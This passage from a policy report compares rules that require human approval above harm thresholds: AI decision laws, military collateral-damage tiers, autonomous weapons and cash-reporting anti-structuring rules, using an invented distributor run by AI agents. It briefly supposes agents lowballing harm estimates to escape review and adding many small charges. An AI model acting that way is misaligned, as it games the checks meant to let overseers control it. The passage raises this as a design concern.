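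The word "solely" leaves a gap, because a firm could have a computer effectively make the decision and an employee formally approve it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a version of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender turned down an applicant with a poor score, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the lender had made the decision.

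The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, as PayTechLaw's *ECJ on data processing practices of credit agencies* explains. According to a commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023), the court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behaved, in which a poor score almost always led to a refusal. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

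The same thing could happen inside the distributor if one agent scores customers who want to pay in instalments and an officer makes the final decision. If the officer refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, the officer is probably just following the score in most of those cases. That may be reasonable if the score is accurate, but a person should then approve the scoring method before the firm uses it, and still approve the refusals.

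Britain has loosened the restriction. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D (Eduverse, *Automated individual decision-making*). The new articles still cover decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and they treat a decision as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement". But organisations can now automate most such decisions without one of the EU's three justifications, provided they inform the person, let them contest the decision and allow them to obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

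An effect test can take a person's circumstances into account, which matters because a $200 fee that is a nuisance to one customer could make another lose their home. But the distributor's harness lacks the information to distinguish between these customers.

### Listing the areas that matter

A list is easier for software to apply, at least where each listed decision needs its own tool.

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists eight areas in which AI systems can count as high-risk. They include education, employment, policing, border control, and essential services such as credit and public benefits. A system in one of these areas can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does only a narrow procedural task, but not if it profiles people. The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can override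 or stop them, and organisations that use these systems must assign trained people who have the authority to do so.

California's privacy regulations cover "significant decisions" about lending, housing, education, work and healthcare. A landlord's system that turns people away only because no flat is vacant does not make a significant decision, according to Fisher Phillips' *New California Regs Will Impact Your AI and Privacy Policies*.

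Colorado's law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to any "consequential decision", a term it defines by seven areas: education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and essential government services. It covers a system only if the system's output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the result. Prices count only if a customer gets a "differentiated price" that is likely to materially limit their access to something in those areas.

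The US government has a similar category for its own agencies. In April 2025 the White House budget office defined AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to credit or housing, and safety. This definition combines both approaches, since a decision must have a serious effect and concern a listed subject.

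| Law | What people must do | Status in late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Intervene on request, where the law allows automation | In force |
| UK data act of 2025 | Intervene on request | In force |
| EU AI Act, Annex III | Oversee the system, with power to override or stop it | Moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| California privacy regulations | Nothing extra if a qualified person already makes the decision | Duties start 1 January 2027 |
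| Colorado SB 26-189 | Review a bad outcome on request, if commercially reasonable | Duties start 1 January 2027, with enforcement on hold |
| US "high-impact" category | Oversee the system and, where appropriate, hear appeals | Agencies had until April 2026 to comply |
| California SB 947 | Corroborate a dismissal or disciplinary decision | Duties start 1 July 2027 |

Colorado has had the most trouble getting its law into effect. Legislators passed a broader version in 2024, then postponed its start from February to June 2026. In April the AI company xAI sued, the US Justice Department joined the suit on its side, and a federal magistrate blocked enforcement (Mondaq, *Colorado AI Law In Flux*, 2026). Legislators then replaced the law before it took effect. The attorney general's deadline for writing the new law's detailed rules is 1 January 2027, the same day businesses must comply (Luitel,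 *Clock is ticking on Colorado's new AI rules*, 2026). The state can't enforce the replacement until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's forthcoming request to block it.

### What the human has to do

Most of these laws would let the distributor's agents act before any review. In Colorado, a firm has 30 days after a bad outcome to explain the decision, and the person might not know to ask for a review until then. A tenant who wins that review may find someone else has moved into the flat.

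The Colorado General Assembly's description of the reviewer is more useful. "Meaningful human review" requires a trained person with authority to approve, change or override the decision. That person must consider the relevant primary evidence, know the main factors behind the system's output and not simply default to that output. Draft rules published in October would add detail, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026).

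California's privacy regulations have a similar test but use it to decide whether a system counts as automated decision-making. According to the law firm Kegler Brown, a system doesn't count if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. The California Privacy Protection Agency, which wrote the regulations, confirms that the duties to give notice and let people opt out apply only to significant decisions made without human involvement. The law firm ZwillGen notes that Colorado has no such blanket exemption.

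California's exemption encourages firms to put a person in charge, but it also rewards firms that do so in name only. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, worries about one person "signing off on hundreds of automated decisions a day". One of the distributor's officers could properly examine 24 decisions a day, at ten minutes each.

California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, is the closest of these laws to a human-approval rule. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee (statute reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947*, 2026). If the employer relies "primarily" on a system's output, it must have a person corroborate the decision, using the system's data or other evidence such as personnel files and witness interviews. An employer that can't corroborate the output may not use it for the decision. When the employer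 tells the employee about the decision, it must also confirm in writing that a person reviewed the decision.

Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill in 2025, calling it "overly broad" and objecting that it burdened businesses using even the most harmless tools (Elletson, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, 2025). That bill would also have covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026).

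Even the narrower law has an unclear boundary, because legislators didn't define "primarily". The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) predicts litigation over this. But once someone shows in a legal case that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer has to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the required steps. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which would pay for three hours and twenty minutes of an officer's time at the distributor. A careful investigation could cost more than the penalty, although a public prosecutor may also seek an injunction and punitive damages.

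The distributor's own rule could combine Colorado's description of the reviewer with SB 947's requirement that a person support the decision before the firm relies on it. It could also borrow Colorado's term "adverse outcome" and hold for review only refusals, dismissals and worse terms. If agents granted 80 of every 100 instalment plans, officers would review the other 20. Some of the 80 customers might get a plan they can't afford, so a person would also need to check a sample of the granted plans.

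### Three decisions under both approaches

Suppose a household asks to pay for a $3,000 heating system in instalments and one of the distributor's agents refuses. An effect test would probably cover this because it is a refusal of credit. The lists cover it too. Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, Colorado's law includes lending services, and California's regulations mention instalment plans.

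The result may change if the agent refuses because it suspects fraud. Colorado excludes activities related to fraud-prevention technology, and Annex III exempts systems that detect financial fraud. Regulators have good reason not to slow down fraud controls, but a household wrongly suspected of fraud is left just as cold as one refused for another reason. The distributor could let the agent block the application immediately and have an officer review it the next day.

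Suppose an agent raises the delivery charge by $2 for a million customers who each order once a year. Together they pay $2 million more a year, but no single customer suffers a significant effect. The agent hasn't made a decision about an individual either, since everybody pays the same. The lists don't cover the increase, because delivering heaters is not a listed area. Even a $2 rise in every insurance premium would probably fall outside Colorado's price clause, since the price is not differentiated and $2 is unlikely to limit anyone's access to insurance.

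In the third case, an automatic quality score falls below a limit and an agent stops all orders from a supplier. If the supplier is a self-employed courier who earns most of his income from the distributor, the effect on him is probably significant under Article 22. Annex III covers some work relationships outside ordinary employment, and California's regulations cover independent contracting. Colorado's employment category requires an actual or possible employer-employee relationship, so it would probably exclude him, and SB 947 covers only employees.

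If the supplier is a company with 30 workers, these protections mostly don't apply. The GDPR protects people's data and gives the company no rights under Article 22. The American federal category mentions effects on an "individual or entity", but it binds only government agencies. All 30 workers could lose their jobs even though no agent has made a decision about any of them. To catch such cases, the distributor could ask its suppliers once a year what share of their sales it accounts for, and require approval before an agent cuts off any supplier above, say, 25%. It could treat suppliers that don't answer as above the limit if they sell it more than $100,000 of goods a year.

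### Small harms to many people

The delivery charge escapes because both approaches look at one person at a time. A simple measure of the whole effect is

total harm = number of people affected × average loss per person

An individual-effect test uses only the second factor. The table applies the formula to five decisions, with a customer's time valued at $15 an hour, or 25 cents a minute.

| Decision | People affected | Average loss | Total harm |
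|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing the instalment plan by mistake | 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Dismissing the worker by mistake | 1 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Adding a minute to the online checkout | 1,000,000 | $0.25 | $250,000 |
| Raising the delivery charge by $2 | 1,000,000 | $2 | $2,000,000 |
| Changing the website's logo | 1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |

If the owners required approval for any decision that causes more than $50,000 of total harm, the rule would cover the delivery charge and the checkout, even though the time lost at the checkout never appears in the firm's accounts. But it would miss the dismissal and the refused instalment plan, so the owners also need a test for serious effects on one person. With both tests, they don't have to decide whether a million losses of $2 are worse than one person losing their home, because either is enough to require approval.

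A count of people affected is easier to automate. The harness could hold any change that applies to more than 10,000 customers, but that would include a change to the logo. If agents made 300 changes on that scale a day, mostly to web pages and newsletters, this rule alone would require more than the officers' 192 reviews. Restricting the rule to changes in prices, contract terms, safety information and the use of personal data might leave only a few to review.

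When the European Commission considers adding a use to Annex III, the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, it must take into account whether the harm could affect many people. But this doesn't require anyone to count the people affected by a particular decision.

This price rise should need human approval even if we don't count it as a harm. The customers' $2 million goes to the firm, and they can buy their heaters elsewhere. That is a fair reason not to ban price rises, but approval only requires a person to look at one first. The owners should want that anyway, since an extra $2 million would raise the firm's pre-tax profit by a fifth. An agent told to increase the margin could also find a hundred small charges like this, and the owners would be ashamed of some of them.

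### Whether anyone can estimate the total beforehand

The formula needs two numbers before the agent acts, and critics could reasonably say that nobody knows them. The average loss from the delivery charge depends on how many customers buy elsewhere and how much trouble that causes them. If the acting agent makes the estimate, it has the same reason to choose a low figure as it had with the supply contract.

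The number of people affected is often easier to estimate than the loss per person. A price change applies to a known set of accounts, which the harness can count without asking the agent. The estimate of the loss per person can be very rough. With a million customers, the delivery charge would exceed the $50,000 threshold even if the average loss were only six cents. Accuracy matters much more when the total is near the threshold, though a mistake in either direction also does less damage there.

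Lawmakers disagree about how much to demand in advance. Colorado's original law would have required impact assessments, which business groups called burdensome and unworkable. Legislators dropped them from the replacement law, as Luitel explains, though cost and politics may have influenced that decision more than doubts about whether assessment is possible. California will still require covered employers to do risk assessments, according to the law firm Littler. The EU AI Act will require public bodies and some private firms, before they first use a high-risk system, to identify the groups it is likely to affect. These assessments cover a system or a use as a whole. The distributor could likewise estimate the harm once for each type of change, instead of asking for a new forecast every time an agent acts.

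The objection is much stronger when the average depends on a rare accident. Suppose an agent shortens the installation instructions for a heater and leaves out a warning. The firm knows how many customers will receive the instructions but not how many will install the heater dangerously. Multiplying a known number by a guess gives a figure that looks more reliable than it is. The owners should ignore the estimate and require human approval, as with other decisions that could injure someone.

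For less dangerous changes, a trial can replace some of the guesswork, but it has to be large enough. If a new checkout page double-charges one customer in 1,000, releasing it to a million customers would overcharge about 1,000 of them. A trial with 1,000 customers has a 37% chance of including none of these errors (0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times). With 3,000 customers, the chance falls to about 5%. Someone also has to notice the error, and a customer who pays twice may not check their bank statement for weeks.

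## Approving the use of force: collateral damage tiers

Armed forces have to estimate harm to outsiders before they act, because nobody can reverse a death. In the US military, this estimate has also helped to determine who must approve a strike. A commander in the field could usually approve one expected to cause few civilian casualties, but if the estimate exceeded a set number, the decision went to someone more senior, in some cases the president. The invented distributor's rule has no such tiers, because it has so far treated the eight officers as interchangeable.

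The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out the method in detail. The next edition is classified, according to the trade newspaper Defense Daily. American targeting doctrine places the collateral damage estimate within a six-phase cycle that starts with the commander's objectives and ends with assessing the strike's results.

### The five levels

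Collateral damage is unintended harm to civilians and their property. Before a strike, officers must answer five questions. Have they positively identified the target? Are there civilians or protected objects in the area the weapon could damage? Could a different weapon or method reduce the harm and still achieve the mission? If not, how many civilians is the strike likely to kill or injure? Finally, is that harm excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and does a higher commander need to decide?

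Trained analysts work through these questions in five levels, each with a result of "low" or "high".

| Level | What the analysts ask | What a "low" result allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the target identified and lawful, and is anything civilian within reach of any conventional weapon? | Almost any conventional weapon |
| 2 | Is anything civilian still within reach if the force uses only guided weapons? | Guided weapons only |
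| 3 | Is anything civilian within reach of one particular warhead? | That warhead, or one with a smaller reach |
| 4 | Would the blast damage nearby buildings, assuming that civilians are indoors? | A particular warhead, usually with restrictions on how it explodes |
| 5 | How many civilian casualties are likely? | A strike at times when the estimate is within the limit |

Analysts stop if the result is low and move to the next level if it is high. This saves effort on simple cases, such as an isolated target in a desert, which need only level 1. Each further level also restricts the commander's choice of weapon, so the commander accepts more risk to the mission in return for less risk to civilians.

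The process also stops if officers haven't identified the target or can't confirm that it is a valid military one. Some targets need a level 5 estimate no matter how far away the neighbours are. For example, a power station that serves both an army base and a town goes to level 5, where analysts count everyone inside as a civilian unless they have better information.

At the first three levels, "low" means that an unprotected person standing outside the hazard area has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. Someone had to choose that 10%, just as the distributor's owners had to choose $10,000.

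At level 5, analysts compare their casualty estimate with the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a number in the operation's rules of engagement. The defence secretary or the president sets this number. If neither has, the regional commander does. If the estimate exceeds the cut-off at every time of day, the Joint Chiefs of Staff require approval from the defence secretary or the president, unless one of them has delegated that power.

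Even a strike with a low estimate may count as "sensitive" and need separate review by a higher commander if it could damage the environment or have serious political consequences. So the military combines a numerical threshold with other triggers, as the distributor would have to. An estimate below the cut-off doesn't make a strike lawful, because the commander must still judge whether the harm would be excessive.

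### One strike through the levels

Suppose a commander wants to destroy an ammunition depot near a three-storey block of flats. Analysts confirm that officers have identified the depot and that it is a lawful target with no civilian use. But the flats are within the hazard area at level 1, and they remain inside it at levels 2, 3 and 4, even after planners choose a more restricted weapon. The analysts therefore have to estimate casualties:

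casualty estimate = affected floor area × people per unit of area × casualty factor

The casualty factor for people indoors is 1 if their building reaches into the inner half of the hazard area, and 0.25 if it reaches only the outer half. The flats have 30,000 square feet of floor space, and 20% of it (6,000 square feet) is in the outer half. The military's population table for the region gives four people per 1,000 square feet at night and one during the day. (All these figures are invented.) The estimate is 6 × 4 × 0.25 = 6 casualties at night and 6 × 1 × 0.25 = 1.5 during the day, which analysts round up to 2.

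| Cut-off | Night estimate: 6 | Day estimate: 2 | Who can approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above | Above | Defence secretary or president, unless delegated |
| 5 | Above | Within | The commander, for a daytime strike |
| 10 | Within | Within | The commander, at any time |

With a cut-off of 5, the commander can avoid asking for higher approval by waiting until morning. This is a good result because the threshold encourages a less harmful strike without anyone senior having to review it.

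But the result depends on uncertain inputs. If families who fled the fighting are staying in the flats all day, the real daytime density could be four people per 1,000 square feet. The daytime estimate should then be 6, and the commander should not decide alone. The analysts would have sent the decision to the wrong person even though they followed the procedure correctly.

### What the estimate leaves out

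The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge many of these problems. They warn analysts never to present the estimate as a precise casualty count, and they require anyone using images more than 90 days old to tell the commander about the added risk. The method leaves out people walking or driving past, unless analysts have precise information about them. It also doesn't account for weapon malfunctions or secondary explosions, such as those from the ammunition in the invented depot.

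Some attacks don't need an estimate. The method excludes tank guns and most aircraft guns, and it does not limit self-defence. When time is short, a spotter on the ground or an aircrew can make a quicker "field" estimate, usually by voice. The instruction calls this a degraded form of the method.

A strike in Mosul in March 2017 shows how serious these omissions can be. As Defense Daily recounts, an American bomb aimed at two snipers set off explosives that Islamic State had planted in the building, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days. The officer who approved the strike didn't know the civilians were there and, according to the investigating officer, would have refused if he had. A higher approver wouldn't have helped much unless somebody had found the missing information.

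The approval tiers are even less useful if officers have identified the wrong person. The casualty estimate counts only bystanders, so it could be zero for a strike on a civilian alone in his car who has been mistaken for a combatant. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, because the military had mistaken an aid worker for an Islamic State bomber. The Pentagon first defended the strike and then admitted the mistake. The Air Force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, among other causes, but found no violation of law. According to the 2015 instruction, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets, so the first of the five questions is the most important.

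### Whether anyone checks the estimates

A tier based on predicted harm is only as reliable as the predictions. To test them, the military could calculate the average number of people killed or hurt in strikes that were predicted to cause two casualties. If the average were eight, commanders would have approved many strikes that should have gone to someone more senior.

Defense Daily found little sign that the military checked its casualty estimates against actual harm. A Pentagon spokesman said it was generally impractical to isolate how well one estimation tool reduced civilian casualties, because so many other factors affect the outcome. Larry Lewis, who had studied civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed and pointed to differences between predicted and actual harm. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting official, said nobody compared expected deaths with actual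 ones because the military had stopped investigating on the ground in 2015. He also recalled using old census figures to plan strikes on Iraq in 2003.

Better checks on collateral damage estimates could benefit commanders as well as civilians. Another Defense Daily article reports the argument that correcting overestimates would give commanders more freedom to act, while correcting underestimates would remedy a systematic error.

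The best-known independent count is *The Uncounted* (2017), by the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal. They visited nearly 150 strike sites in northern Iraq and found that one in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. This is strong evidence that the military missed many deaths after strikes, but it doesn't show how wrong the pre-strike estimates were, because Khan and Gopal compared their findings with the official death count.

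### The incentive to estimate low

If strikes expected to cause more than five civilian casualties need higher approval, a commander who wants to strike quickly has a reason to prefer an estimate of five to one of six. Planners can lower the estimate by choosing a different weapon or time of day, which makes the strike less dangerous. The analyst can also lower it by choosing more favourable assumptions, which leaves the danger to civilians unchanged.

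The method for estimating collateral damage leaves some choices to analysts. When buildings near a target vary in strength, for example, analysts may base the estimate on the weakest or assess each one separately. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recognise that assuming weaker buildings can raise the casualty estimate and assuming stronger ones can lower it, so they ask analysts to be consistent and to tell the commander what they assumed. Analysts must also be trained and certified, but they may work for the commander who wants the strike.

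None of the evidence here shows that American analysts deliberately lowered their estimates to avoid higher approval. An unusual number of estimates exactly at the cut-off would be suspicious but not conclusive, because honest planners also adjust the strikes themselves to avoid higher approval. Investigators would need to compare the estimates with the actual casualties. If strikes estimated to kill five people killed far more than expected, while those estimated to kill two or ten did not, deliberate underestimation would be a likely explanation.

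The distributor's agents would have the same reason to estimate low, as with the supply contract. The firm could have a separate model make the estimates and judge that model only by how closely its estimates match later outcomes.

### The end of the numerical cut-offs

According to Defense Daily, the Pentagon says it stopped using casualty cut-offs in 2018 and removed them from its doctrine because they were neither effective nor useful. The worked example therefore describes an older version of the system. The Pentagon kept damage estimation, and an operation's rules of engagement presumably still specify who can approve which strikes, but outsiders can't tell how much those rules depend on predicted casualties.

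Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who helped run the air campaign against Islamic State, traced the cut-offs to the first night of the war in Afghanistan in 2001. A military lawyer stopped a drone strike on the Taliban leader Mullah Omar because nobody could prove that the four people with him were bodyguards. Commanders later sought a number agreed in advance so that they could act without this argument during an operation. The limit was 30 in Iraq in 2003. Under President Obama, it was zero for most targets until the military relaxed its rules in late 2016.

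When Gersten needed to exceed the limit, he phoned his superiors, sometimes in the middle of the night. He said they let him use his own judgement "100 times out of 100". His superiors may have treated approval as a formality, but the same approval rate could also result from a threshold that discouraged bad requests. Gersten probably didn't call about strikes he expected them to refuse, and some officers may have changed a strike to avoid making the call.

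Defenders of the cut-offs thought these limits discouraged some strikes. Chris Woods, director of the monitoring group Airwars, said there was strong evidence that lower cut-offs led to better outcomes for civilians, although he gave no figures in the article. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch valued the cut-offs because they forced officers to discuss civilian casualties at all. David Deptula, a retired general, argued that a cut-off of zero backfires because it prolongs the war and gives a group like Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. This is the harm from waiting in the earlier formula, though here much of it falls on other civilians.

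### How presidents have moved the line

American presidents have also changed who approves strikes outside conventional war zones, where the main limit on civilian harm has been set in words rather than numbers. Obama's *Presidential Policy Guidance* of 2013 required "near certainty" that a strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. Senior officials from several agencies reviewed proposed targets, and the president decided if they disagreed or if the target was an American.

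In 2017, President Trump replaced this with a system in which the president approved a general plan for each country and commanders could then approve strikes under it. The new rules still usually required near certainty that civilians would not be harmed, but allowed exceptions. President Biden tightened the rules again in 2022, generally requiring the president's approval before the military could target a particular person. In February 2025, CBS News reported that Trump had once more given commanders wider authority to order strikes and raids.

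Each president could therefore use a memorandum to move strikes into a different tier without changing how analysts estimate casualties. Any new owner of the distributor who finds approvals slow is likely to put similar pressure on its rule.

### Reports on Israel's limits in Gaza

The New York Times reported in December 2024 that, on 7 October 2023, Israel's military gave mid-ranking officers the power to approve strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians each. In most earlier cases the limit had been much lower. According to the newspaper, the military also limited the total number of civilians put at risk to 500 a day, but removed that limit two days later. Officers could then approve any number of strikes as long as each risked no more than 20 civilian deaths.

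A separate investigation by the magazine +972, *'Lavender'* (2024), relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said that an AI system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that the target was a man. The sources also said that officers knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. According to them, the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander.

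The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. It said analysts must examine each target independently and officers assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm case by case. It acknowledged to the Times that its rules had changed after 7 October but said its forces had followed the law.

Both investigations depend heavily on anonymous officers, and outsiders can't compare their accounts with the army's records. But if the reports are accurate, target identification was a weak point as well as the casualty limit. In every 1,000 names, about 100 people would have been wrongly marked, and they would not have counted as civilians under the limit. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each target can process 180 an hour, but probably can't establish whether an intelligence file describes the right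 man.

### Approving the weapon instead of the strike

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, governs how the American military develops and uses such weapons. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS written before the directive's 2023 revision, explains that the directive neither bans these weapons nor requires a "human in the loop". The 2023 version instead calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

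The directive requires senior officials to approve some types of weapon, which is different from approving each attack. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the under secretary for policy must approve a covered system before formal development begins and again before the military fields it. The under secretary for research must join them in the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

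Reviewing the weapon is much like approving a role for the distributor's agents, because one decision covers many later actions in both cases. But the reviewers can't know every place where soldiers will use it. A system that works safely in an empty desert could be dangerous in a city, so someone still has to limit where and when it operates.

Some defensive weapons are exempt. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), these include operator-supervised systems that target objects, such as incoming missiles, to protect bases and their personnel from sudden or overwhelming attacks. The distributor's exception for contaminated food is similar.

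The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review for an "urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) regards this as a significant loophole and cites a 2019 Pentagon statement that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Breaking Defense infers that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or the military had granted waivers to those that did, though it adds that later Pentagon statements were more ambiguous. A tier's boundary might be sensible even if no case has required review in seven years, but the people responsible for the tier should be able to show which cases came close and who exempted them.

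In a June 2026 memorandum, Trump ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains. Annual review should help, because an old definition of autonomy may miss new systems. It could also loosen the directive faster, since the memorandum called for the military to adopt AI more quickly.

AP notes that AI can shorten the time needed to identify and strike a target. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, said he could imagine AI determining which targets to hit, but that people must have confidence it will use violence only where they intend. The Pentagon is also planning a command for autonomous warfare, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed two months before an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm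 up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If the military fields many more autonomous weapons, approval of each design will matter more, because officers will have less time to consider each attack.

No treaty specifically requires a person to approve an autonomous weapon's attacks, although the general laws of war apply. States have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to prepare elements of a possible agreement for the convention's review conference in November 2026. The states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

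### Nuclear launch

The collateral damage method does not apply to nuclear weapons, which the US government has committed to keeping under human control however accurate automated systems become. Its 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. In November 2024, President Biden and China's President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

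This rule has no tiers and no cut-off, so nobody can avoid it by predicting fewer deaths. It suits a decision that is extremely rare, can't be undone and could kill millions. But the commitments are political statements with no shared system to check compliance, and the statement by Biden and Xi didn't specify how much of the warning and planning AI may do. A president who has ten minutes to respond to an apparent attack depends almost entirely on what the warning system reports. The American promise is stronger on this point because it also covers the actions that inform the decision.

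## Stopping actions from being split: the record of cash reporting

Anyone can try to avoid a threshold by splitting one large action into smaller ones that each fall below it. The United States has long experience of this because banks there must report cash transactions above $10,000, and a customer can make several smaller transactions instead.

A bank, casino or money-transfer business must file a currency transaction report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, even if nothing about the customer is suspicious. The duty comes from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and a Treasury regulation of 1972. The report identifies the person handling the cash and anyone they are acting for. It goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau which keeps a database that investigators can search.

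The protections against splitting came later. Congress made splitting a crime in 1986, the Treasury told banks to add related transactions together in 1987, and Congress authorised reports of suspicious activity in 1992. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recounts most of this history in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024).

### Which deposits count as one

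Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), a bank must treat several cash transactions across its domestic branches as one if it "has knowledge that they are by or on behalf of any person" and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. Weekend deposits count towards the next business day, so $6,000 on Saturday and $6,000 on Monday count as $12,000 and must be reported. But the bank totals deposits and withdrawals separately, so a customer who pays in $6,000 and takes out $6,000 on the same day does not trigger a report.

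Splitting cash transactions is called structuring. The US Code's section on it, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, applies only to people who act "for the purpose of evading" a reporting rule. Suppose a customer makes three cash deposits of $9,000:

| How the customer makes the deposits | Does a bank file a currency transaction report? | Is it a crime? |
|---|---|---|
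| At one bank on one day | Yes, for $27,000 | Only if the customer was trying to avoid a report |
| On three days, because the customer's shop takes $9,000 a day | No | No |
| On three days, to avoid a report | No | Yes |
| At three banks on one day, to avoid a report | No | Yes |

The shop and the customer who spreads the deposits over three days to avoid a report differ only in their purpose, so the bank's records look the same for both.

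Banks also have to decide whose transactions to add together. In *Currency Transaction Reporting Aggregation*, FinCEN considers a man who owns several separately incorporated businesses. His ownership alone does not require the bank to combine their cash transactions. Whether it must do so depends on all the facts.

GAO found that banks interpret the duty differently. Some record who brings in the cash for every transaction, and one large bank does so from $500. Three other large banks don't collect this information for transactions below $10,000, so they could easily miss one courier who deposits $9,000 for each of two firms.

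Combining too many transactions in one report also causes problems. One bank told GAO about reports that named more than 750 parties, and some investigators said that large combined reports mix unrelated transactions and hide the money trail.

### Proving the purpose

In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino. He came back a week later with $100,000 in cash, and a casino official told him it would have to report any cash payment above $10,000. The casino lent him a limousine and an employee, and he went from bank to bank buying cheques for $9,500 each. When one bank said it would have to report a purchase of two cheques, he cancelled the purchase. He then paid off $76,000 of the debt, the value of eight such cheques.

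In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the US Supreme Court overturned Ratzlaf's conviction, five to four. He admitted that he had meant to avoid the reports, but the law punished only people who broke it "willfully". The majority read this as requiring prosecutors to prove he knew that splitting cash to avoid the reports was illegal. It noted that people may split cash for fairly harmless reasons, such as a fear that burglars will learn about a large deposit. Under the government's reading, a shop owner who deposited $9,500 in cash twice a week to reduce her risk of a tax audit would be a criminal.

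The four dissenters replied that someone who splits up tens of thousands of dollars so that a bank won't report the transactions already knows that the government regulates them. Later in 1994, Congress sided with the dissenters by deleting the word "willful" from the structuring law, as Williams explains in *The Willful Standard in Bank Criminal Statutes*. The penalty for structuring is now up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases, according to FindLaw's copy of the statute.

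Prosecutors still have to prove that the customer knew about the reporting rule and meant to avoid it. This was easy with Ratzlaf because the casino had told him about the rule, but most customers are never told. TRAC, which compiles data on federal prosecutions, listed only four convictions under the section partway through fiscal 2026, though its count may leave out cases where structuring was a secondary charge.

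### Suspicious activity reports

Banks must also file a suspicious activity report when they suspect a crime, including when deposits appear to be split. This duty generally applies to transactions of $5,000 or more, or $2,000 or more at money-transfer businesses. It is a general standard that backs up a fixed rule, much like the anti-abuse tests in tax law. A teller can report three $9,000 deposits made on three days without having to prove why the customer made them.

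Financial institutions filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports and 20.5 million currency transaction reports in fiscal 2024, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). GAO found that they also reported more than 900,000 instances of structuring each year from 2019 to 2023. Many investigators told GAO that the $10,000 threshold is useful partly because criminals know about it and, in trying to stay below it, behave in ways that banks notice.

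Innocent people also keep their transactions below the reporting threshold. Bank staff told GAO that some customers dislike giving personal details and break up a large transaction when they learn about the form. The bank may then have to report them as suspicious, and that report includes more personal information than the original form required.

In October 2025 FinCEN and the banking regulators issued guidance that a bank need not file a suspicious activity report merely because a customer's transactions are at or close to $10,000. The bank needs some reason to suspect that the customer is trying to avoid a cash report. The House Financial Services Committee (2026) has urged FinCEN to put this guidance into its final rule on banks' anti-money-laundering programmes. The guidance should spare many shops with steady takings from being reported, but banks may also miss a careful launderer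 whose only suspicious feature is the size of the deposits.

### How much investigators use the reports

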